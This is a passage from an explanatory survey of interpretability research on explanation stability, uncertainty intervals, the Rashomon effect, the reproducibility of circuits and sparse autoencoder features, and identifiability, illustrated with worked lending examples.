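| RoBERTa (0.125 billion) | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The larger models gave much more stable explanations. Size may not be the only reason, because BERT and RoBERTa also have a different design. All six models are now fairly old.

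The kind of edit mattered too. Removing words changed the top word in 83% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa and in 20% for the others, though some of these changes are unavoidable because the removed word is sometimes the top word. Edits that kept the meaning, by using synonyms or retranslating the text, changed the top word in 2–3% of cases for both groups. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the business software company Workday, also report that auditors objected because correcting a typo changed the reason a BERT-type model gave for flagging a record.

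*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that paraphrasing lowered a consistency score for BERT's SHAP explanations by 11–14%, even when the label stayed the same. This is less reassuring than Zhang's result but doesn't necessarily conflict with it, because Zhang's main measure covers only the top word.

The explanations that language models write also vary. In *RobustExplain* (2026), researchers altered the record of each user's behavior and measured how much the explanations that models gave users for recommendations changed. Stability averaged about 0.51, and the largest model scored about 8% higher than the small ones. The score fell by only 1.7% between mild and severe alterations. If the alterations were the main cause of the instability, the score should have fallen more, so much of the instability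 may come from wording. The score also counted changes in how the text was organized, which can happen without any change in the reasons.

### A setting that reverses the answer

The model and the input can both stay fixed while an explanation changes sign. Suppose a model's output depends on one feature through $f(x) = x^3 - x$, and someone with $x = 0$ asks how the feature affects the output. A method like LIME fits a straight line to the outputs near zero. Let it give equal weight to every point within a distance $h$ and ignore the rest. The slope of the best line is

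$$\frac{\int_{-h}^{h} x f(x)\,dx}{\int_{-h}^{h} x^2\,dx} = \frac{2h^5/5 - 2h^3/3}{2h^3/3} = \frac{3h^2}{5} - 1.$$

| Half-width of the window, h | Slope | Share of the variation in output that the line captures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 99% |
| 1.29 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | +1.4 | 64% |

Depending on $h$, the feature seems to lower the output, have no effect or raise it. Each slope correctly describes its own window, because the output falls as $x$ rises from 0 to about 0.58 and then climbs steeply. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that settings like $h$ can heavily affect an explanation even though users may not understand them or know they exist.

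Reporting how well the line fits would expose the worthless explanation at a window of 1.29, but it wouldn't show which window is right for the user. The line for a window of 0.5 fits almost perfectly, yet someone relying on it to plan an increase in the feature from 0 to 2 would expect the output to fall by 1.7, when it would rise by 6. The window should match the size of the change the user has in mind. If nobody knows that size, the software could show the slope for several windows.

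### Agreement between methods

People trust a measurement more when different instruments agree. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this idea from the philosophy of science to explanations. They count an explanation as robust only if different methods with the same goal agree on one model and differ between models. If two methods return $X$ and $\hat X$ in comparable form, the conditions for models $f$ and $f'$ are

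$$d\big(X(f), \hat X(f)\big) < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad D(f,f') > \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(f), \hat X(f')\big) > \varepsilon',$$

where $d$ is the difference between two explanations and $D$ is the difference between two models. Without the condition about different models, two methods that merely traced the outline of every object would pass, because they would always agree. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions, since different models can sometimes deserve the same explanation.

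They also require each method to be robust by itself before anyone compares it with others. It should give similar explanations in similar cases and different explanations in different ones. A method fails this requirement if its heatmaps stay the same after someone randomizes the network, or if they change with the coding of the pixels, as in the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues.

The criterion doesn't apply to methods that answer different questions, as SHAP and LIME often do. It also depends on thresholds that Schuster and Boge leave to the context, so no method can fail it until someone sets them.

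Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if the methods would make different mistakes. In the earlier example of a blood marker diluted by drinking water, five methods would have given a doctor the same misleading answer. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. They add that researchers need to use cases with known answers to measure how often explanations that meet their criteria are correct.

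### When the model itself is unstable

The main objection to measuring robustness is that a model may process similar inputs very differently, in which case faithful explanations should differ too. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that sends an input of 2.99 down one branch and an input of 3.01 down another. The branches may use entirely different features, so the correct explanations may have little in common.

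The lending model from earlier has such a jump at an income of £45,000. Consider two applicants with late payments on record, one earning £44,900 and the other £45,100. The bank refuses both, with scores of 0.2 and 0.4. A clean record would raise the lower earner's score by 0.1 and the higher earner's by 0.5, so only the higher earner would then get a loan. The applicants are almost identical and get the same decision, but giving them the same explanation would mislead at least one of them.

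At the other extreme, a bank could send every applicant the same scores, say 0.5 for income and 0.5 for the record. Yeh and colleagues point out that this constant explanation gets the best possible result on max-sensitivity but is worthless.

Ghorbani and colleagues accept the objection for their own experiment. They write that the gradient correctly measured the network's slope at both the original image and the altered one, and that the heatmaps differed because the network itself was fragile. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove that a smoother model guarantees more stable explanations from SHAP and several other methods.

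Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to separate the explanation method's instability from the model's. When they added a little random noise to an image, the network misclassified about half of the copies, and slightly more noise raised that to 85%, so a test that compares the heatmaps of such copies partly measures the network's weakness. They therefore compared only similar images that get nearly the same output. With this measure, explanation methods kept the same ranking whether the network was well or badly trained, whereas with an older measure, integrated gradients came last on one well-trained network and fourth on its badly trained counterpart.

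A model can reach the same output for different reasons. For example, the function $x^3 - x$ is zero at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but its slope is −1 at the first point and +2 at the second.

Robustness can also conflict with usefulness. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no attribution method can give explanations that both change gradually with the input and always point toward a change that would help the user. One of the paper's examples comes from van Erven's attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card.

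Suppose the system subtracts the background's brightness from the person's and rejects photos where the gap is between −0.5 and 0.5. Users can change the gap by at most 0.6. The only solution is to raise the gap if it is 0.2, for instance by darkening the background, and to lower it if it is −0.2. An explanation that changed gradually between these two photos would have to pass through zero, so it would recommend no change for some photo in between, even though the user could fix it.

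Fokkema and colleagues expect helpful advice and robustness to conflict in most non-trivial models, since even a simple quadratic function is enough to cause the conflict. They would put helpful advice first when a user wants to change a decision. They also suggest listing all the options, such as darkening or lightening the background. The list can then gain or lose an option as the photo changes, without the advice suddenly reversing.

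### Does stability cost faithfulness?

The simplest way to stabilize an explanation is to average it over nearby inputs. SmoothGrad does this by adding random noise to an image many times and averaging the gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that with this averaging, $L$ is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. Halving the noise makes the explanation more local but doubles the limit on $L$.

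Averaging an accurate explanation over similar applicants can make it wrong for one of them. For the two applicants with incomes near £45,000, averaging the effect of a clean record over incomes on both sides of the line gives about 0.3. The lower earner would then expect a clean record to raise her score from 0.2 to 0.5, enough for a loan, but it would only raise it to 0.3.

Averaging can also cancel errors. Yeh and colleagues measured this with infidelity, which is lower when an explanation better predicts changes in output. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, smoothing gradient × input halved max-sensitivity but lowered infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. So modest smoothing didn't make explanations less accurate in these tests, though it barely improved faithfulness on photographs.

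Other results are mixed. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method they tested but the least faithful, as measured by a score that relies on replacing pixels. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested methods on simple models with known answers and found LIME the least robust but the most accurate. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that a stabilizing step slightly lowered some methods' faithfulness on the usual scores but raised it on new scores designed to tolerate noise. The paper introduced both the step and the new scores, so the improvement is weak evidence that the step helps.

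*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) concludes that every method has to balance robustness against faithfulness in a way that suits the task. Lee and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, because different methods should then reveal common themes. LIME's result shows that robustness is no substitute for faithfulness. Stability also doesn't prevent deception, since people can build models whose explanations hide the biases those models rely on.

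According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the real conflict is between describing the model at one point and describing it across a neighborhood. For $x^3 - x$, the slope of −0.85 is close to the function's actual slope at zero, while the slope of +1.4 better summarizes the wider range.

### Blaming the explanation or the model

Bove and colleagues trace instability to the explanation method, the model or the user's idea of which cases are similar. If only a setting or the encoding of the input has changed, the model is not the cause, and the instability counts against any explanation that doesn't state the setting or the reference point.

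When an input changes slightly, we can test the explanations before and after the change by running the model. For the applicants earning £44,900 and £45,100, the bank can change the records to clean and see the scores rise by 0.1 and 0.5, the amounts given in the explanations. The jump therefore comes from the model, and the bank should ask whether £200 of income ought to make such a difference. Smoothing the explanation would hide the problem, but training a smoother model might fix it. Yeh and colleagues found that training networks to withstand small changes to their inputs made gradient explanations more stable and more faithful.

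For the rippled networks that classify photographs, whether instability is a flaw in the explanation depends on what the user wants to know. The gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to the pixels. But Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation changes much more than the model's output does, it must poorly predict the effect of larger changes at some nearby input. Someone who reads a heatmap to learn which parts of a photograph matter is probably thinking of larger changes, such as covering the dog's face, so for them the instability counts against the heatmap.

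Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also say that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer tracing an error may want an explanation that includes every quirk of the model. A scientist using the model to study a disease needs to know which features it relies on consistently. They argue that the scientist's explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself.

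## Uncertainty: putting error bars on an explanation

The scores in an explanation are estimates, because software calculates them from a limited number of model runs and limited data. Critics argue that such an estimate isn't evidence unless it comes with its likely error, since readers otherwise can't tell whether a difference between two scores is real. Similarly, if a poll puts one candidate at 51% and another at 49%, readers can't tell who is ahead without knowing how many people the pollster asked.

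Most researchers still seem not to report the error in their explanations. Ghidini writes that reporting it is "not yet a common practice", and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) makes the same complaint about research on circuits. Neither paper counts how often researchers report it, so these are informed impressions.

### Three sources of error

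Suppose a bank explains a refusal with a SHAP score for the applicant's income. The score could have come out differently for any of these reasons:

| Source of error | Why the score could have been different | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling inside the method | Thirty features have over a billion combinations, so the software tries a random selection | More draws |
| Finite data | The bank trained its model on the past applicants it happened to have, and compares her with them | More applicants |
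| Choice of model | Another model might predict repayment equally well but rely less on income | More data may rule out some models, but often not all |

An interval for one of these errors usually leaves out the other two, so a reader needs to know which kind it is.

### Is 0.30 really more than 0.26?

Software usually estimates a Shapley value by averaging a feature's contributions over a random sample of the orders in which the features can be revealed. Suppose it makes 100 independent draws for each of two features and gets 0.30 for income and 0.26 for the payment record, and the individual contributions have a standard deviation of 0.5.

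The standard error of each score is $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, and the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2}$, or about 0.07. The difference is 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so income may matter more or less than the record. Even if the true gap is exactly 0.04, a new run would put the two features in the wrong order about 29% of the time.

With $n$ draws for each feature, the interval extends $1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.5^2/n}$ either side of the estimated difference. This distance is 0.04 when $n$ is about 1,200, so that many draws would settle the order if the estimated gap stayed the same. But the gap might shrink in the new run. The bank would need about 2,450 draws for each feature to have an 80% chance of settling the order when the true gap is 0.04.

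Ranking many features is harder. Ten features make 45 pairs, and if all ten mattered equally, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false differences on average. Molnar and colleagues complained in 2020 that most methods for measuring feature importance ignored this. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) offers tests designed for rankings. Researchers can use them on existing scores to check whether the top few features are the right ones and in the right order. The paper also gives procedures for choosing the top features with a limited risk of error, and reports tests of its methods on SHAP and LIME.

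Researchers also need to know how much a method's output varies between runs before they can test whether something else changes it. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested whether explanations change when a model receives a range, such as an age band, instead of an exact number. When the random draws were kept the same, LIME's feature rankings before and after the change had a typical correlation of at least 0.986. Two runs of LIME on the unchanged data, with different draws, had a correlation of only 0.944. A researcher who had changed the draws and introduced the bands at the same time could easily have attributed LIME's own random variation to the bands.

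### Intervals for sampled scores

KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP values, runs the model on random subsets of the features and fits a regression to the outputs. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) shows how to estimate the error of the scores during the same run, which adds almost nothing to the running time. The paper suggests stopping when the largest standard error is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the bank's scores ran from 0 to 0.30, the threshold would be a standard error of 0.003. Reaching it with simple random draws would take about 28,000 draws per feature, far more than the bank needs to rank income and the record.

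The software package *shapr* (2025) applies a similar rule to many people at once. It adds combinations of features until the error in the scores is small enough for the median person, so the error could still be too large for almost half of the people.

Most such intervals assume that the average of the draws follows a normal distribution. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) argues that this can make the intervals inaccurate, because the assumption becomes exact only as the number of draws grows without limit. Suppose a feature changes the output by 1 in one combination out of 200 and has no effect in the others. There is a 61% chance that 100 draws all miss that combination. The software would then report a score of exactly 0 with an interval of zero width.

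Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, built versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that report intervals, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. They treat the model's output for an altered input $z$ as

$$y = \phi \cdot z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the list of feature scores, $\varepsilon$ is the part of the output that the linear formula misses, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of each altered input, as in LIME. From the sampled outputs, the method calculates which values of $\phi$ are plausible and reports a range that should contain the true score 95% of the time.

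To check these ranges, Slack and colleagues calculated them from 100 altered inputs and compared them with scores from 10,000, which they treated as the true scores. They used two data sets about people, four kinds of photograph and seven handwritten digits. BayesLIME's ranges contained the true score 91–97% of the time and BayesSHAP's 88–98%, so the ranges were roughly as reliable as claimed.

The "truth" in this check is only what LIME or SHAP would report after many more draws. For the function $x^3 - x$ discussed earlier, more draws would make BayesLIME more certain of a slope of −0.85 with a narrow window, and equally certain of +1.4 with a wide one. BayesLIME also estimates the size of $\varepsilon$, which doesn't shrink to zero when a straight line fits badly, so a user should look at both this estimate and the uncertainty in the slope.

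It is less clear whether people understand such intervals. In a study by Slack and colleagues, 31 people tried to recognize digits after the researchers had hidden the parts that an explanation marked as important. They made more mistakes when the researchers chose the explanations by BayesLIME's measure of uncertainty (30.7%) than by LIME's usual measure of fit (25.7%). This is some evidence that the explanations with less uncertainty were better. But the task didn't require anyone to interpret an interval, and Slack and colleagues leave it to future research whether intervals help people trust explanations to the right degree.

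### Error from finite data

An explanation can have no sampling error and still be uncertain. The refused applicant in the four-cell lending model had a SHAP score of −0.25 for her income. With only two features, the software can try both orders, so every run gives the same score.

That score is an average over the past applicants the bank compares her with. Her income scores 0 when she is compared with a low earner, −0.40 with a high earner who has paid late, and −0.60 with a high earner who has a clean record. If half of past applicants are low earners and a quarter are in each of the other two groups, the average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.26. If the bank has records of only 100 past applicants, the standard error is 0.026 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to −0.20.

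The bootstrap gives a similar interval without a formula:

1. Draw 100 applicants at random from the 100 on record, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate the score using the drawn applicants.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

This interval covers the score that the same model would give if the bank had unlimited records. It doesn't account for the bank having also trained the model on limited data. To include that, the bank would retrain the model on each new sample before recalculating the score. The interval would then describe the models that this training procedure tends to produce, which may interest the bank more than the applicant.

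Some researchers want to know how important a feature is across a whole population, not just for one person. A common measure is how much of the variation in an outcome a linear regression explains. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) uses the Shapley rule to divide that amount among the features, and gives a formula for a confidence interval around each share. It also gives a test of whether two shares differ, which is needed to support a claim that one feature ranks above another. The formulas are approximations that improve as the sample grows.

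### Many models that predict equally well

More data may not remove the remaining source of error. Very different models can predict an outcome about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting a feature's importance across all models that are nearly as accurate as a chosen reference model. They define a model's reliance on a feature as

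$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected error of } f \text{ after scrambling the feature}}{\text{expected error of } f \text{ without scrambling}}.$$

A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the error. Suppose a bank is willing to accept any of these models, because their errors are all within 0.005 of the best:

| Model | Error | Error after scrambling income | Reliance on income |
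|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.180 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.103 | 0.103 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.104 | 0.260 | 2.5 |

A bank that explained only model A would report a reliance of 1.8. The range from 1.0 to 2.5 is more informative because it shows that a model can ignore income and do almost as well. The range depends on the tolerance, though. If the bank accepted only models within 0.001 of the best, only model A would remain and the range would be just 1.8.

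Fisher and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals for this range on simulated data with a known answer. In every setting, at least 95.9% of the intervals contained the true range. They also checked whether the intervals contained the reliance of the process that generated the data, which was curved while all the models were straight lines. With moderate curvature, the intervals still worked, but those from an ordinary bootstrap of a single model began to miss too often. With stronger curvature, both methods failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value. The intervals for the range were typically two to four times as wide as the ordinary ones.

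The set of good models can depend heavily on the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a 124-case data set 500 times, and the number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one sample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, where zero means no importance, so some good models didn't need it. In another sample, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model seemed to need it.

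They therefore combine the two ideas. For each bootstrap sample $b$, they find the set $R_b$ of all good models and measure how important feature $j$ is to each one. They then average the results over the samples:

$$RID_j(k) = E_b\left[\frac{\text{number of models in } R_b \text{ with importance at most } k}{\text{number of models in } R_b}\right].$$

The result is a distribution of importance, from which a researcher can read an average or a range. In simulations with known answers, the ranges calculated from one data set contained the true process's importance on new data sets 95% of the time. The other methods' ranges missed it almost every time for at least one feature. The 95% figure may not carry over to other problems, because this method's ranges came from a rule for drawing box plots, which isn't designed to give 95% coverage.

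Donnelly and colleagues used the method to look for genes associated with high levels of HIV in infected cells. The top gene, LINC00486, had a 78.4% probability of being important, and nobody had previously linked it to HIV. This percentage is the average share of good models in which the gene had positive importance, not the chance that the gene affects the virus. It still helps a laboratory decide which of 100 candidates to test first, particularly because most of the others scored very low.

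The main limitation is that researchers need to find every good model. At the time of the paper, they could do this for decision trees, linear models and some close relatives of linear models, but not for neural networks, the models people most want explained.

### Should the interval include the choice of model?

Ghidini would leave uncertainty about the model out of the explanation's interval, which would then cover only the error from limited data. On this view, researchers should deal with model uncertainty while they are building the model, before they explain it, and should check for sampling error when they test the algorithm. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) takes the opposite view. Researchers who each explain a single model may draw conflicting conclusions from the same data, because their models happen to rely on different features.

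The disagreement mostly goes away once someone states whether the explanation is about a model or about the world. One particular model refused the loan applicant. Other models the bank might have trained are irrelevant to why this one refused her, so including them would widen the interval unnecessarily. If an equally accurate model would have approved her, she might reasonably complain about the bank's choice of model, but not about the explanation.

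A scientist looking for genes that matter in HIV has no special interest in any one model. Training forces the scientist to pick one, which hides the uncertainty about which genes matter. The interval for a gene's importance should therefore include its importance in the other good models.

Sometimes people want to explain a model they can't inspect. Fisher and colleagues tried to find out how much COMPAS, the system for predicting new arrests, depends on race and sex. They had the scores of 3,373 defendants but not the formula. They looked at a wide class of models that could reproduce the scores fairly well, and concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors. Here the range of models represents outsiders' uncertainty about one fixed model. The conclusion holds only if at least one of the models that reproduce the scores well relies on race and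 sex as much as COMPAS does.

### How much circuits vary

Researchers who look for circuits in language models usually report a single circuit for each task. Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG, a popular method, vary. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how the model's output would change if each connection's signal were replaced with its signal from a contrasting prompt, because testing every replacement directly would take too many runs. It then averages these estimates over many prompts, and the researcher keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects as the circuit.

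They compared circuits by their overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. Across three small language models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the prompts with the bootstrap and 0.79 when they generated new prompts of the same kind. It was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, which they did for only two of the tasks.

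The figure for new prompts may be the fairest estimate of what another team would find if it repeated the work. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it contains less information than a new set of the same size. With an overlap of 0.79, two circuits of 20 connections would share about 18, which is much less alarming than an overlap of 0.56.

Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In one model, Méloux and colleagues looked for the circuit that completes a range of years with a later year. The most typical circuit had 28 connections. When they changed how the method averaged scores and what it used to replace signals, they got a circuit with 10 connections, only three of which were in the first circuit. Yet each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so researchers couldn't use error bars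 to choose between them.

On another task, working out who receives something, two settings produced circuits that had only one connection in common. This is weaker evidence of instability, because the circuit from every setting was a poor explanation, disagreeing with the model on more than two-thirds of the prompts.

Some of the variation is real, because a connection can matter for one sentence and not for another. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated the scores exactly in GPT-2 small, an old language model, a connection's importance typically varied between prompts by about half its average. The gradient estimates varied more, often by over 100% of the average. Averaging over 100 prompts would cut a variation of 50% to a standard error of 5%, but a connection whose score is near the cutoff could still be included in one circuit and left out of the next.

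Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and report the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They note that their measure counts all connections equally, so a circuit with a stable core and a few changing minor connections would look less stable than it is. Reporting how often each connection appears would distinguish the stable core from the connections that change.

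### How much sparse autoencoder features vary

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the random numbers it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random start. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two were similar enough in both how the autoencoder detects the feature and how it writes it back. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features for the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

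The overlap fell as the autoencoders got larger and rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent, and earlier studies of small autoencoders had found that over 90% of features were shared. Features with readable descriptions did not always reappear. One feature responded to words common in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting when it was active, but its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation and short linking words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders divide up a model's activity in a useful way but do not list the features the model truly uses.

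The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of a model's activity with a reference autoencoder trained on activity from 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, one type of autoencoder reproduced the model's activity nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, the share of closely matching features rose to 29%.

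Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated the probability that a feature similar to each one found would appear in another run. The average was about 75%. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Their autoencoders were smaller than most of Paulo and Belrose's, which may partly explain the higher figure.

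Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features were also more often about fragments of words (39%, against 11% for stable features). Although the individual unstable features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the model's activity. Similarly, two mapmakers could describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest.

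This makes the instability less worrying for someone who wants to reproduce a model's activity, but not for someone who wants to claim that a particular feature detects lying. To support that claim, they need to know how likely that feature is to reappear. They also need a comparison with random networks, because a feature could reappear reliably and still reflect only the text.

### The cost of error bars

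Putting error bars on sampling error adds little computing time, which matters to practitioners who already find explanations slow. KernelSHAP and BayesLIME can estimate the error from draws they have already made. Narrowing the interval takes longer, because halving its width requires four times as many draws. A bank that can't run that many can report the wider interval.

Slack and colleagues derived a formula that predicts, from a small first batch, how many draws an explanation needs. For images of the digit 4, the prediction ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision they asked for. Any fixed number would therefore be more than some images need and too few for others. They also found that choosing altered inputs where the explanation was most uncertain, instead of at random, made the process up to twice as fast.

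A bootstrap for circuits can also take little compute. A connection's score on one prompt doesn't depend on the other prompts, so a researcher can calculate all the scores once, save them, and repeat only the averaging and selection.

The objection is strongest when the error bars require retraining. Few teams could train 96 autoencoders on a leading language model, but even ten extra runs would be informative. If a feature reappeared in nine of them, the 95% interval for its true rate of reappearance would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it reappeared in none, the rate would probably be below 31%. These ranges are wide, but they would separate most stable features from most unstable ones if, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, few features lie in between.

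## Identifiability: when several explanations fit equally well

In the earlier bank example, all the high earners own homes and nobody else does, so an auditor who sees only the model's decisions can't tell whether the model relies on income or on home ownership. Seeing another million applicants of the same kind wouldn't help, but the auditor could find out by submitting one made-up application from a high earner who rents.

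Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if only one explanation of the allowed kind fits the available evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the lack of this property as one of four faults, and each fault needs a different remedy.

| Fault | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
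| Estimation error | A SHAP score changes when the software draws a new sample | More draws or data, and an interval |
| Misspecification | A straight line fits a curved model badly | Reporting the remaining error, or allowing more complex explanations |
| Non-identifiability | Two different circuits reproduce a model's output perfectly | Asking more questions, or allowing fewer explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read a property from a network, and a researcher reports that the network uses it | A null model, or a narrower claim |

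### What makes a task identifiable

To say whether a task is identifiable, researchers first have to define the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with three choices:

- **The questions**, and how often each one comes up. A question might be "What does the network output?" or "What would it output if we set this unit to 1?" The symbol for this distribution of questions is $\mu$.
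- **The allowed explanations**, $\mathcal{E}$, such as all circuits or all linear probes.
- **The measure of error**, $D$, which compares an explanation's answer with the true one.

Write $q(N)$ for the true answer to question $q$ about network $N$, and $S_e(q)$ for the answer that explanation $e$ gives. The expected error of the explanation is

$$L_\mu(e) = E_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\big].$$

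An explanation's expected error is how far its answers are from the network's, on average, over many randomly drawn questions. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest expected error. Researchers can agree in advance to ignore trivial differences, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1. If even the lowest error is high, none of the allowed explanations is good enough.

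Familiar tests fit this form. For example, when researchers report a probe's accuracy, they ask which label goes with some internal activity, usually allow only linear formulas as explanations, and measure error as the share of wrong labels. Researchers who use such tests make all three choices, often without saying so.

### Two pathways to the same output

The paper's smallest example is a network with one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1. The network copies $X$ to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals $X$, and either unit alone would be enough to produce it.

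The allowed explanations are the four possible circuits: $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$, $\{A,B\}$ and the empty circuit. A circuit is run with every unit outside it set to 0. If a question involves changing a unit outside the circuit, the change doesn't affect the circuit's answer.

| Question | Network | $\{A\}$ | $\{B\}$ | $\{A,B\}$ | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output? | X | X | X | X | 0 |
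| What if we set A to 0? | X | 0 | X | X | 0 |
| What if we set A to 1? | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 0 |
| What if we set B to 0? | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |
| What if we set B to 1? | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected error, first question only | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected error, all five questions | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows assume that $X$ is 1 half the time and that the questions are equally common. For example, $\{A\}$ leaves out $B$, so it wrongly predicts an output of 0 when someone sets $A$ to 0 and $X$ is 1, and it is also wrong when someone sets $B$ to 1 and $X$ is 0. Its answers to two of the five questions are therefore wrong half the time, which gives an expected error of 0.2.

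Three circuits, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$, are perfect when judged by output alone. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out $\{A,B\}$, even though it is the only one that answers all five questions correctly. That still leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, and no rule that treats the two units alike can choose between them, because swapping the units leaves the network unchanged.

The difference matters to someone who wants to stop the network from outputting 1. If they believed the explanation $\{A\}$ and disabled that unit, the network would still output 1 because of $B$. Researchers have seen this in language models, where other components compensate when one is removed.

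Someone who has asked only the first question should report that either unit is enough. Further questions can rule out perfect explanations but not add any, so asking fewer cannot make this task identifiable. The extra questions to ask were obvious here, but in a large network a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and researchers may not know where to look.

### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

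The auditor's problem and the two-pathway problem have different causes. The bank's model may use only income, but the auditor can't establish this from the evidence. This is underspecification, and it mainly affects methods that look for patterns without changing anything inside the network, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. The two-pathway problem is overdetermination, because the network contains two mechanisms that can each produce the output alone. It mainly affects methods that remove or replace components.

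*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends narrowing the class of allowed explanations to address underspecification and asking richer questions to address overdetermination. Narrowing the class needs care, since an auditor who allowed only explanations based on income would get a unique answer only by assuming it. The paper acknowledges this and recommends reporting the restriction as an assumption. Submitting the made-up application is better because it produces new evidence.

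### Counting explanations in small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) searches in two ways for explanations of networks small enough to search thoroughly, and counts them. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

In the first, they ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with its activity. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

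In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. So this kind of intervention, which was enough to choose between explanations in the two-pathway example, did not single one out here.

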